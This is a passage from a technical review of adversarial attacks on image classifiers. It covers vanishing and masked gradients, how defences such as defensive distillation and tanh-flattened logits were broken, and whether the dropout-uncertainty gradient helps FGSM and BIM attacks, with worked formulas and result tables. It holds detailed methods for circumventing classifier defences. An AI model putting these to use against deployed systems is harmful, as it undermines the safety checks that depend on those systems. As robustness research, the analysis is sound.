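For the first digit, all three planes contain misclassified images, so the extra loss doesn't help the attacker. For the second digit, a loss of 0.285 rules out an error because it is below log 2, but following the uncertainty gradient leads to a wrong prediction.

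The plots show a real failure of the loss gradient, but it doesn't involve the target function, because the plotted loss is the learned model's own and a higher value counts as success. The loss gradient at the clean image doesn't point to the highest loss within the budget. Iterative attacks address this by recomputing the gradient after each step, whereas the plots follow the starting gradients in straight lines. The plane of the loss and uncertainty gradients also contains each gradient's own line, so over the same range its peak must be at least as high as any loss along either line. Many other second directions might have raised the peak too, and two images can't show that uncertainty is a particularly good choice.

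### When the gradient vanishes

An exact gradient can still be useless. The best-known case is saturation, which happens when the model is very confident in the correct class. The cross-entropy gradient includes the factor −(1 − p), the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's raw score, or logit, where p is that class's probability. This slope is close to zero when p is close to 1. In a two-class model with a logit of 5, p is 0.9933 and the slope is about −0.0067. At a logit of 10, the slope is −0.000045. At about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1, and the computed slope becomes zero.

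A small slope alone does not stop FGSM, BIM or PGD under the max norm, because they use only the sign of each gradient entry. Multiplying the whole gradient by 0.0067 leaves the signs unchanged. These attacks fail when the gradient is so small that rounding errors outweigh it or turn it into zeros.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, can leave an attacker with a gradient of zero. It trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, dividing the logits by a constant called the temperature during training but not in use. This makes the logits much larger. Carlini and Wagner measured their average total size at 482 with a temperature of 100, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network, and found that the gradient usually rounded to zero. The paper that introduced the defence had reported that the attack success rate on MNIST fell from 91% to 0.5% as the temperature rose from 1 to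 100. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which compute their objective from the logits, succeeded on every image.

An attacker can also fix the problem by changing the loss to target a particular wrong class. The slope of this loss with respect to the target class's logit is that class's probability minus 1, which is close to −1 when the model is confident of the right answer. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2022) tested both kinds of attack on a distilled CIFAR-10 network with ε = 3/255. Ordinary BIM caused an error of any kind on 15.0% of images, while BIM aimed at the class "cars" made the model answer "cars" on 57.2%. The targeted attack succeeded more often, even though its goal was harder, because its loss still had a usable gradient.

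The same paper proposes a defence that flattens both kinds of loss. It passes the logits through tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and +1, after training with a high temperature so that the outputs are close to those limits. The probability of the correct class is then at most 0.45, so the loss is always at least about 0.80, but the slope of tanh is almost zero. With this defence, BIM's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% to 0.95%. But tanh is an increasing function, so it doesn't change which class scores highest, apart from ties due to rounding. An attacker who can read the network can therefore remove tanh and attack the rest of the network. None of the six attacks in the paper does this, so its results don't show that the network is robust.

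### Ordinary networks

The same failures occur in networks not designed to resist attack. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that the loss was close to zero for many of the images on which FGSM or PGD had failed. They corrected for this by attacking again, targeting the model's second most likely class.

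They corrected for a second problem too. A ReLU unit passes on a gradient only while it is active, and a max-pooling unit only from its largest input. A perturbation can switch these units, after which the old gradient describes a network that is no longer in effect. In one small network, an FGSM step with ε = 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the max-pooling units. Lee and Chandrakasan replaced both with smooth approximations when computing the gradient. At ε = 4/255, the two corrections together had these effects on robust accuracy:

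| Network and data | FGSM | FGSM, corrected | PGD | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 28.66% | 6.89% | 6.26% | 0.07% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0.02% | 0% |
| WideResNet-28, SVHN (house numbers) | 49.74% | 34.30% | 4.06% | 3.69% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 11.32% | 7.44% | 7.94% | 4.22% |

The uncorrected PGD attack had as many random starts as the corrected one had attempts, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. The corrections matter a lot for FGSM, which uses only one gradient. PGD already succeeds on nearly all images against most of these networks, so no correction or auxiliary signal can improve it much there.

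PGD with too few steps can make a network look more robust than it is, though. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with excessive weight decay and another with none. Against five steps of PGD, the network with weight decay kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for the other. Against a hundred steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%. The weight decay had made adversarial examples slower to find but hardly reduced their number. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also describes measured robustness as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation.

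Lee and Chandrakasan measured how much PGD misses with several starts by comparing it, on one small MNIST network, with an exact answer from mixed-integer programming, which in effect checks every perturbation within the budget. With ε = 0.4, the network's true robust accuracy was 52.40%. Its accuracy under PGD with five starts was 54.96%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for about 2.6% of the test images. The corrections recovered a third of these. The network's designers had trained it specifically to make such proofs possible, and PGD may miss more on other networks.

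### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are too small, noisy or misleading to lead an attacker to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR and found that seven relied on masking. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, using the budgets set in the defences' original papers.

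Some of the defences contained steps with no useful derivative. For example, a filter that rounds pixels to a few levels gives the same output after almost any tiny change, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran such a step normally to get the model's answer, but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it works far better for the attack than the exact one.

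Other defences changed the image or the network at random each time, so a single gradient described only one draw. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws instead. Some defences ran an optimisation loop before classifying, which acts like a very deep network, so its gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by searching over a different set of variables, chosen so that the gradient did not have to pass through the loop.

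They also listed warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, or an unlimited one leaves it below 100%.

These tests are still in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with an attack that estimates the gradient by evaluating the loss at nearby points. The exact gradient should guide an attack better than the estimate does. It did for every model except one with a Laplace kernel, and the paper concludes that this model is masking its gradients.

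*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes the problem as still evolving. Some settings of TRADES, a form of adversarial training, make a model look more robust than it is. Other defences clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it, and attack software has computed incorrect gradients through the cleaning stage, so faulty code can mislead even a white-box attacker.

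### Networks trained by reinforcement learning

A recent experiment shows how poor a guide a model's own gradient can be. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by having them guess labels and rewarding correct guesses. During training, half of the guesses came from uniform random choice. They compared a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained in this way with the same network trained as usual:

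| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, Euclidean budget of 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Images made on the ordinary network, same budget | 5.81% | 8.29% |
| PGD with sign steps, ε = 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack (random search without gradients) | 11.60% | 11.96% |

A Euclidean budget of 7, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, allows a typical change of about 32 brightness levels at every pixel. When Zou and colleagues raised the budget from 0.25 to 7, the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning fell only from 75% to 56%. This is surprising for an undefended network, and is one of the warning signs above. The images made on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%, so adversarial examples within the budget are plentiful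 and PGD failed to find them.

The Auto-PGD result is harder to interpret. The paper gives the same Euclidean budget of 7 for Auto-PGD as for plain PGD, yet the ordinary network is three times as accurate under Auto-PGD, and the figures for both networks are close to those for sign steps at 8/255. Auto-PGD may have run with a different budget from the stated one. If so, its results don't show that a better optimiser overcomes the masking.

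Zou and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to the combination of unstable gradient directions and small gradients. To track the directions, they measured the cosine of the angle between successive gradients, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and negative when they partly oppose each other. It was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and about −0.2 for the other. If step t has length ℓₜ and θᵢⱼ is the angle between steps i and j, the distance R from the original image satisfies

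R² = Σ ℓₜ² + 2 Σ ℓᵢℓⱼ cos θᵢⱼ, with the second sum over all pairs i < j.

The attack took 250 steps of length 0.3. In a constant direction, 24 steps would use up the perturbation budget. If the directions were unrelated, all 250 steps would move the image only about 0.3 × √250 = 4.7 from its start. The gradients were also smaller during the attack, about 0.1 in length compared with 0.6. But PGD rescales every gradient to a fixed step length, so their size probably matters less than the paper suggests.

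*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. Defences that manipulate gradients can make the directions that reveal this data harder for a particular optimiser to find, while leaving them in place.

### What remains of the argument

The case for an auxiliary signal is stronger if it doesn't rely on the model's approximation error. An attacker with exact gradients can still miss adversarial examples, because a higher loss doesn't always mean a misclassification and because a local gradient may be zero, erratic or directed towards the wrong local maximum. A second signal is useful if it leads to an adversarial example in those cases, even if it doesn't describe the model more accurately. The smoothed gradients that broke the 2018 defences were less accurate than the exact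 ones, and the images that fooled the network trained by reinforcement learning came from the gradients of a different network.

Stated like this, the argument applies equally to a model that matches its target function perfectly but has a rough or saturated loss. It also suggests that uncertainty should help most in one-step attacks and against models that mask their gradients. The gain can only be small against an ordinary network that PGD already fools on nearly every image. Other methods also take less computation than using uncertainty. A margin loss on the logits, a switch to a targeted loss, more steps and more random starts have all fixed failures of cross-entropy without using uncertainty, so a hybrid attack would have to find adversarial examples that these methods miss with the same number of gradient computations.

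## How is a model's uncertainty measured, and what does its gradient add?

The gradient of the uncertainty can help an attacker only if it points in a different direction from the gradient of the loss. How much the two directions differ depends on the kind of uncertainty and how the attacker measures it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a coin toss. The best forecast is 50% heads, and no number of further tosses will improve it. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 presents the same problem. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. It is high where the training data fit several quite different models, and more data there would reduce it.

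A single network outputs one set of probabilities, which doesn't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If it gives "cat" a probability of 70%, perhaps 30% of such pictures show something else, or perhaps the training data contained no pictures like this one. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, one has to compare the predictions of several models that all fit the training data.

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two versions of this comparison. One measures how far plausible models differ from their common average, and the other measures how far they differ from one particular model already in use. An attacker has one fixed target, so the difference from that model seems more useful, but Tuna and colleagues measure the spread around the average.

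### Where the other models come from

The principled way to measure a model's uncertainty is to use a Bayesian neural network. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weight settings, and updates it on the training data to get a posterior, which gives more probability to settings that fit the data well. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability, comes closest, but it is far too slow for networks of practical size.

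Monte Carlo dropout takes much less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with it can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. On this view, each random pass through the trained network gives the prediction of one sampled model. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) warns that the estimates depend on choices that have little to do with the data, such as the dropout rate and the strength of weight regularisation. Dropout can also be added after training, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes networks modified in this way from networks trained with dropout.

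A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five by default. All five train on the whole training set and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Training each network on its own random resample of the data made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

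Tuna and colleagues chose dropout because it needs only one trained network and because they could differentiate the resulting variance. An ensemble's uncertainty is just as easy to differentiate, so only the first reason favors dropout over an ensemble.

### Three measures on three passes

Suppose T passes produce the class probabilities p₁, …, p_T for C classes, with average p̄. The entropy of a set of probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), is zero when one class is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The common measures are

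predictive entropy = H(p̄),

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ),

mean variance U = (1/C) Σ_c (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ(c) − p̄(c))².

Predictive entropy includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information removes the aleatoric part by subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes, which leaves the disagreement between them. Tuna and colleagues use the mean variance over T = 50 passes, which also measures disagreement.

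In a two-class example, three passes assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to the correct class. The average is 0.7, so the predictive entropy is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.611. The passes have entropies of 0.325, 0.611 and 0.693, which average 0.543, so the mutual information is 0.611 − 0.543 = 0.068. The squared distances of the three probabilities from 0.7 are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, which gives a variance of 0.0267. The other class has the same variance, so U is also 0.0267. The table adds two more inputs.

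| Correct-class probability in three passes | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Mean variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.068 | 0.0267 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.998, 0.992, 0.982 | 0.053 | 0.0025 | 0.00004 |

The passes in the second row agree that the input is ambiguous, so only the predictive entropy is above zero.

The third row adds 4 to each logit used for the first row. The logits disagree exactly as much as before, but the variance falls by a factor of about 600 and the mutual information by a factor of about 27.

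Toure and Stephens (2026) explain the collapse in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. The variance of a probability with mean p̄ can't exceed p̄(1 − p̄), so it must approach zero as a prediction becomes confident, however much the models' logits disagree. They also show that mutual information is roughly half the sum of each class's variance divided by its mean probability. For two classes, this becomes the variance divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄), which Jain and Bates (2025) also discuss in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. It gives 0.063 for the first row, close to the exact 0.068. Dividing by p̄(1 − p̄) offsets part of the collapse, but mutual information must still be low when the average prediction is confident because, as Smith and Gal note, it can't exceed the predictive entropy.

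### Differentiating the measures

Once the attacker has fixed the random set of units for each pass, every measure is an ordinary function of the input x. The gradients are

∇H(p̄) = −Σ_c log p̄(c) ∇p̄(c),

∇(mutual information) = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_c log(pₜ(c)/p̄(c)) ∇pₜ(c),

∇U = (2/CT) Σₜ Σ_c (pₜ(c) − p̄(c)) ∇pₜ(c).

The gradients of mutual information and variance weight each pass by how far its prediction lies from the average. A step along either gradient raises probabilities that are above the average and lowers those below it, which moves the passes' predictions further apart. None of the formulas include the correct label y.

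Each of the T passes needs a forward computation and a backward one. Schweighofer and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes. By that count, a loss gradient takes as much computation as 3 forward passes, and an uncertainty gradient with T = 50 takes as much as 150, so a step that uses both takes 51 times as much computation as a step that uses the loss alone. Running the passes as one batch takes less time but the same amount of computation. If the early layers contain no dropout, the attacker can reduce the computation by running those layers once for all the passes. In Tuna and colleagues' network for MNIST digits, three of the four convolutional layers come before any dropout.

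Fewer passes would take less compute but give a noisier estimate. If the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from 50 passes is typically off by about 20%, and one from five passes by about 70%. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, used gradients of the uncertainty to map which parts of a picture make a model uncertain. They found the raw gradients noisy and often close to zero, since the uncertainty values are so small. For an attack that uses only the gradient's signs, the noise matters more than the small size because it can flip the signs.

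### What is new in the gradient: two classes

A simplified calculation shows how much of the uncertainty gradient the loss gradient already contains. Let z be the correct class's logit minus the other class's, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and the decision boundary is at z = 0. The cross-entropy loss and the entropy of a single network have these slopes with respect to z:

dL/dz = −(1 − p), dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p).

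| z | p | Slope of loss | Slope of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.88 | +0.21 |

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss or the entropy with respect to the input is its slope in z times ∇z. While the model classifies the input correctly, both slopes are negative, so the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel. FGSM uses only these signs, so a step on the entropy is identical to a step on the loss. Once the input crosses the decision boundary, the signs are opposite at every pixel, and increasing the entropy moves the input back towards the boundary.

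The dropout variance is different, because it depends on how the logit varies between passes. Now let z stand for the average logit, v for its variance over the passes, p for the probability at the average logit, and s = p(1 − p) for the slope of p there. If the logit varies only a little, each pass's probability differs from p by about s times the difference in its logit, so

U ≈ s²v,

∇U ≈ s² [2(1 − 2p) v ∇z + ∇v].

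When the model is right, p is above one half and 1 − 2p is negative, so the ∇z term points the same way as the loss gradient. This term is zero at the decision boundary and reverses beyond it, as the entropy gradient does. Only ∇v, the direction in which the passes' logits spread apart, adds information that the loss gradient doesn't contain.

This fits the two digits that Tuna and colleagues examined, where the loss and uncertainty gradients had the same sign for most pixels. But those networks had ten classes, so the match is only suggestive.

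An attacker who wanted ∇v to have more influence could choose another measure. Under the same approximation, the mutual information is about sv/2, and its gradient is (s/2)[(1 − 2p) v ∇z + ∇v], which gives ∇v twice as much weight relative to ∇z as the previous measure does. The gradient of the logit variance itself is just ∇v.

New information need not be useful, though. Take a model whose logit is 2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two hidden units, and treat these as the inputs. Dropout removes each unit with probability r and divides the survivors by 1 − r to keep the average unchanged. The variance of the logit is then

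v = r/(1 − r) · (4h₁² + h₂²).

Raising either activation raises v, whichever class that unit supports. Let h₁ = 0.6, h₂ = 1 and r = 0.1, so the logit is 0.2 and the model is barely correct. With a budget of 0.1, a sign step on the loss lowers h₁ and raises h₂. The logit becomes 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1, and the model misclassifies the input. A sign step on the variance raises both activations, because the ∇v part of the gradient outweighs the ∇z part this close to the boundary. The logit becomes 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3, which is farther from the boundary than before.

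In a deep network, ∇v may just as well point towards an error, but the formula doesn't require it to point towards the wrong class. The approximation can also be wrong when removing a unit changes the logit by a large amount. With h₁ = 1.5 in the same model, removing the first unit moves the logit from 2.2 to −1.1, and the formula gets the sign of the slope for h₁ wrong.

### More than two classes

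With three or more classes, the entropy gradient is no longer parallel to the loss gradient, even before the boundary. The slope of the entropy with respect to the logit of class i is −p(i)(log p(i) + H). Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.50, its strongest rival 0.45 and a third class 0.05. The slopes are:

| Class | Probability | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
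| Correct | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| Strongest rival | 0.45 | +0.45 | −0.03 |
| Third | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.11 |

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, so its gradient mostly raises the third class and slightly lowers the wrong class closest to overtaking the correct one. Following it may therefore lead an attack to a different wrong class than cross-entropy would, which could help or hurt the attack. But entropy is computed from one ordinary forward pass, so any benefit comes from weighting the same logits differently, not from epistemic uncertainty.

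For the dropout variance, the covariance matrix Σ of the logits replaces v, and the matrix J of derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the logits replaces s. The variance is then approximately the sum of the diagonal entries of JΣJᵀ, divided by C. Changes in J still depend only on the gradients of the average logits, though these are weighted differently than in the loss gradient. The change in Σ corresponds to ∇v.

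### Does the estimated uncertainty rise where the model is wrong?

The case for following ∇v depends on the spread being larger where the model is likely to err. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that dropout mainly shifts the decision boundary slightly back and forth. Dropout therefore marks inputs near the boundary as uncertain and misses errors well inside the wrong class's region. The factor s² in the calculation has the same effect because it is largest at the boundary.

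Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025, *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*) tested dropout variance on small regression problems, where there are no class probabilities to affect it. They fitted a curve to points with a gap in the middle. A Bayesian network and a Gaussian process, another standard Bayesian method, were more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout network's variance was about the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors inside a hole in the data, but its variance was no higher there. If v is this flat in an image classifier, ∇v is small and most of the uncertainty gradient repeats the loss gradient.

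Tuna and colleagues' own straight-line regression example did show more dropout uncertainty away from the data. The two results are compatible if this uncertainty grows with the size of the activations, as in the formula for v above. Activations can keep growing along a line outside the training interval, but they need not grow in a gap between data points. Both experiments are tiny, and neither settles how dropout behaves on images.

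Smith and Gal mapped a dropout network's uncertainty over a two-dimensional space of generated images of digits. The uncertainty was reasonable near the training data, but farther away the map had "holes" where the network confidently classified meaningless images. Combining several dropout networks trained from different initial weights filled some of the holes.

Schweighofer and colleagues designed QUAM to find disagreement between models that the usual estimators miss. It takes a trained network and an input, and adjusts the weights until the network predicts a chosen class for that input, while a penalty keeps its loss on the training data almost unchanged. It repeats this for each class. If it succeeds, it has found a model that fits the training data about as well but predicts a different class. Dropout and ensembles seldom find such models, according to the paper, because ordinary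 training tends to produce networks that rely on the same features. On a small two-class problem where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo provided the reference, only QUAM reproduced the high uncertainty far from the decision boundary.

Images have no reference answer, so the paper tests how well each score separates two groups. In the table, 0.5 means the separation is no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect. The ensemble for the ImageNet tasks combines networks of different sizes.

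| Groups to separate | Entropy of one network | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits and other handwritten characters | 0.888 | 0.876 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| ImageNet pictures and unfamiliar objects | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| ImageNet pictures and unaltered photographs that fool classifiers | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Correct and wrong predictions on ImageNet | 0.867 | 0.796 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

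The last row is most relevant to Tuna and colleagues' premise that high epistemic uncertainty marks the places where a model is wrong. Dropout does help identify those places, but the plain entropy of one network, computed without sampling, identifies them better. The ImageNet test may understate what dropout can do, because those networks use it only before the last layer. QUAM does better, but it optimises a set of weights for every class and every input, so it would hardly be practical to repeat at each step of an attack.

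Recent work disagrees about how much ensembles leave out. Jain and Bates split epistemic uncertainty into a part due to random training and a part due to the particular sample of training data. Ensembles capture only the training part. The data part was 11% as large as the training part on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet and 66% on a set of 900 pictures of skin lesions. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, consider this omission serious and add that ensembles also miss bias. If every sampled model makes the same mistake, the models agree and the estimated epistemic uncertainty is low. In their example, all ten networks in an ensemble failed to follow a rapidly oscillating curve. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty stayed low there, and the error appeared in its estimate of noise in the data. They recommend treating such estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

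*Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that the estimates can still be trustworthy for particular inputs if the model satisfies a condition the paper calls epistemic calibration. But it proves that the spread of such a model's predictions can't include the bias. This is a problem for the idea that uncertainty corrects for a model's approximation error, because an error that all the sampled models share adds nothing to their variance or to its gradient.

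## What happens when an attack follows uncertainty, alone or with the loss?

Tuna and colleagues replaced the loss gradient in FGSM and BIM with the gradient of the dropout variance U. They also built a hybrid attack that uses both gradients, which succeeded more often than the loss-only attack on all three datasets. The attack that used uncertainty alone did about as well as the loss-only attack in some of their tests and worse in others, and it did far worse in another researcher's experiment.

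### The algorithms

The one-step attack is FGSM with U in place of the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓU(x)).

The iterative attack, uncertainty BIM-A, works as follows:

1. Record the class that the network predicts for the original picture.
2. Run the current picture through the network 50 times with dropout on, and compute the gradient of U.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, then clip the picture to the budget.
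4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the allowed number of steps runs out.

Neither attack needs the correct label. BIM-A tries to change the network's original prediction, which is correct for every picture that Tuna and colleagues attack.

Uncertainty BIM-B begins in the same way but continues after the prediction changes. From then on it subtracts each step instead of adding it, so U falls and the picture moves deeper into the wrong class. An attacker might want low uncertainty because, as *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* explains, some defences expect adversarial inputs to have high uncertainty.

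The hybrid attack adds two steps of size α, one for each gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓU(xₜ)) + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The combined attack computes the uncertainty gradient with dropout on and the loss gradient with dropout off. Like BIM-A, it stops at the first wrong prediction. It needs the correct label, which the attacks that use only uncertainty do not.

The hybrid attack takes the signs of the loss gradient and the gradient of U before adding them, which gives the two equal weight. When a network is confident, U and its gradient are tiny, so if the attacker added the raw gradients, the loss would determine the direction at nearly every pixel. With signs, a pixel moves by 2α if the two agree and doesn't move if they disagree. In the MNIST experiments, α is 0.03 and ε is 0.15, so a pixel that starts at 0.50 and has two positive signs at each step goes to 0.56, then 0.62, then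 0.65, which is the limit. BIM would need five steps to get there. For the two digits whose loss surfaces Tuna and colleagues plotted, a first hybrid step would move 88% and 82% of the pixels.

A bad estimate of the uncertainty does little harm to the hybrid attack. If the uncertainty sign at a pixel were pure noise, the pixel would move by 2α half the time and not move the other half. That averages to α in the direction given by the loss, the same as in BIM. An attack on uncertainty alone would, on average, not move such a pixel at all.

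### Why BIM-B can undo its own success

Tuna and colleagues explain the weakness of BIM-B by suggesting that the uncertainty may peak beyond the decision boundary. A picture that has only just crossed the boundary may not have reached that peak. BIM-B then lowers the uncertainty by moving the picture back into the original class.

The two-class approximation from the discussion of gradients, U ≈ s²v, shows when this happens. The factor s² is largest exactly at the boundary. If the variance of the logit, v, were the same everywhere, the top of the hill would be at the boundary too. If v grows as the picture moves into the wrong class, the top shifts into the wrong class. Suppose that v is 1 at the boundary and grows by 65% each time the logit z falls by 1:

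| Logit z | Prediction | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Right | 0.043 |
| 0 | Tie | 0.063 |
| −0.2 | Wrong | 0.068 |
| −0.5 | Wrong | 0.071 |
| −0.8 | Wrong | 0.068 |
| −1.5 | Wrong | 0.047 |

An attack that reaches z = −0.2 has fooled the network, but lowering U from there moves it back across the boundary. At z = −0.8, the attack is past the peak of U, so lowering U moves it further into the wrong class. The outcome can therefore depend on the size of the step that crosses the boundary.

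The pseudocode in the preprint by Tuna and colleagues makes this problem worse. Once the prediction has changed, the attack lowers U for all the remaining steps, even if the picture returns to its original class. In that case, the attack makes the network more confident in the right answer. A loss-based BIM-B doesn't have this problem, because it keeps raising the loss on the correct class, which pushes the picture away from that class.

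### What Tuna and colleagues found

Tuna and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The networks classified 99.05% and 91.15% of the clean test pictures correctly. The dropout rate was 0.25, though the paper also gives 0.5 for Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they took an 11-layer VGG network pretrained on ImageNet, kept its convolutional layers fixed, and retrained the later layers for ten epochs, reaching 89.07% accuracy. The iterative attacks took ten steps of 0.2ε on the first two datasets and five steps of 0.3ε on CIFAR-10.

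The printed budgets were 0.15 for MNIST, 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.2/255 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is a fifth of one brightness level, or one fortieth of the usual budget for that dataset. Surprisingly, a single step of this size fools an ordinary network on 72% of pictures. This may be partly because the VGG network needs pictures enlarged to 224 by 224, which have 150,528 values instead of 3,072, so many more small changes add up.

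These are the attack success rates in the journal version:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, loss | 46.81% | 59.28% | 72.42% |
| FGSM, uncertainty | 47.29% | 62.89% | 71.52% |
| BIM-A, loss | 82.56% | 82.96% | 89.44% |
| BIM-A, uncertainty | 76.09% | 84.83% | 86.77% |
| BIM-B, uncertainty | 65.43% | 71.71% | 82.98% |
| BIM-A, hybrid | 85.14% | 90.13% | 91.06% |

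The hybrid attack gains 2.6 points over the loss-only attack on MNIST, 7.2 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. After subtracting any pictures that only the loss-only attack fools the network on, these gains amount to about 15% of the loss-only attack's failures on MNIST, 42% on Fashion-MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10. With nearly ten thousand pictures per dataset, the differences are too large to be sampling noise. The preprint reported similar gains of 2.8, 7.1 and 2.0 points, although it used only about 54% of the CIFAR-10 test set. But each dataset has just one network architecture and neither version reports repeated training runs, so it's hard to say how much the gain would vary between networks.

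Attacks that follow uncertainty alone perform more like attacks that follow the loss when they take one step than when they take many. The two versions of FGSM, a one-step attack, differ by half a point on MNIST and by less than four points on every dataset. This would be expected if the two gradients have the same sign at most pixels of a correctly classified image. Switching from FGSM to the multi-step BIM-A improves the loss-based attack more than the uncertainty-based one on every dataset. On MNIST, the loss-based attack gains 35.8 points and the uncertainty-based attack gains 28.8. A likely reason is that the part of the uncertainty gradient that agrees with the loss gradient shrinks to zero at the decision boundary, so the last steps depend on how the spread of the logits happens to change. Tuna and colleagues describe the two kinds of attack as performing similarly, which is fair for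 FGSM but overstates the similarity for BIM-A on MNIST.

The table also indicates how often BIM-B moves a picture across the decision boundary and then back again. Apart from the random dropout draws, uncertainty BIM-A and BIM-B are the same attack until the first wrong prediction, so the gap between their success rates must come from these pictures. They make up about one in seven of the pictures on which BIM-A succeeds on MNIST, slightly more on Fashion-MNIST, and about one in 23 on CIFAR-10. The paper describes a loss-based BIM-B but reports no results for it.

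The paper doesn't report how many images the uncertainty attack succeeded on where the loss attack failed. If there are many, the two signals find different adversarial examples, and even running the two attacks one after the other would be worthwhile. If there are few, the hybrid's advantage must come from the path it takes as it changes the image.

One worked example suggests that the hybrid attack is faster because it moves pixels further per step. To make the network read a handwritten 6 as a 4, the loss-based attack needs 11 steps, the uncertainty-based attack 13 and the hybrid 6. (The listed setting for MNIST is ten steps, so this example must have used a different one.) In the preprint, the same digit takes 4, 4 and 2 steps respectively. The hybrid needs about half as many steps both times, as one would expect from an attack that moves most pixels twice as far per step.

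The same team later combined the loss with epistemic uncertainty in a second attack (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2022, *Uncertainty as a Swiss army knife*). As before, they took the uncertainty from the network's final probabilities and tested the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that it produces more effective adversarial images. The result extends the team's earlier work but isn't an independent check on it.

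### Attacks that follow entropy

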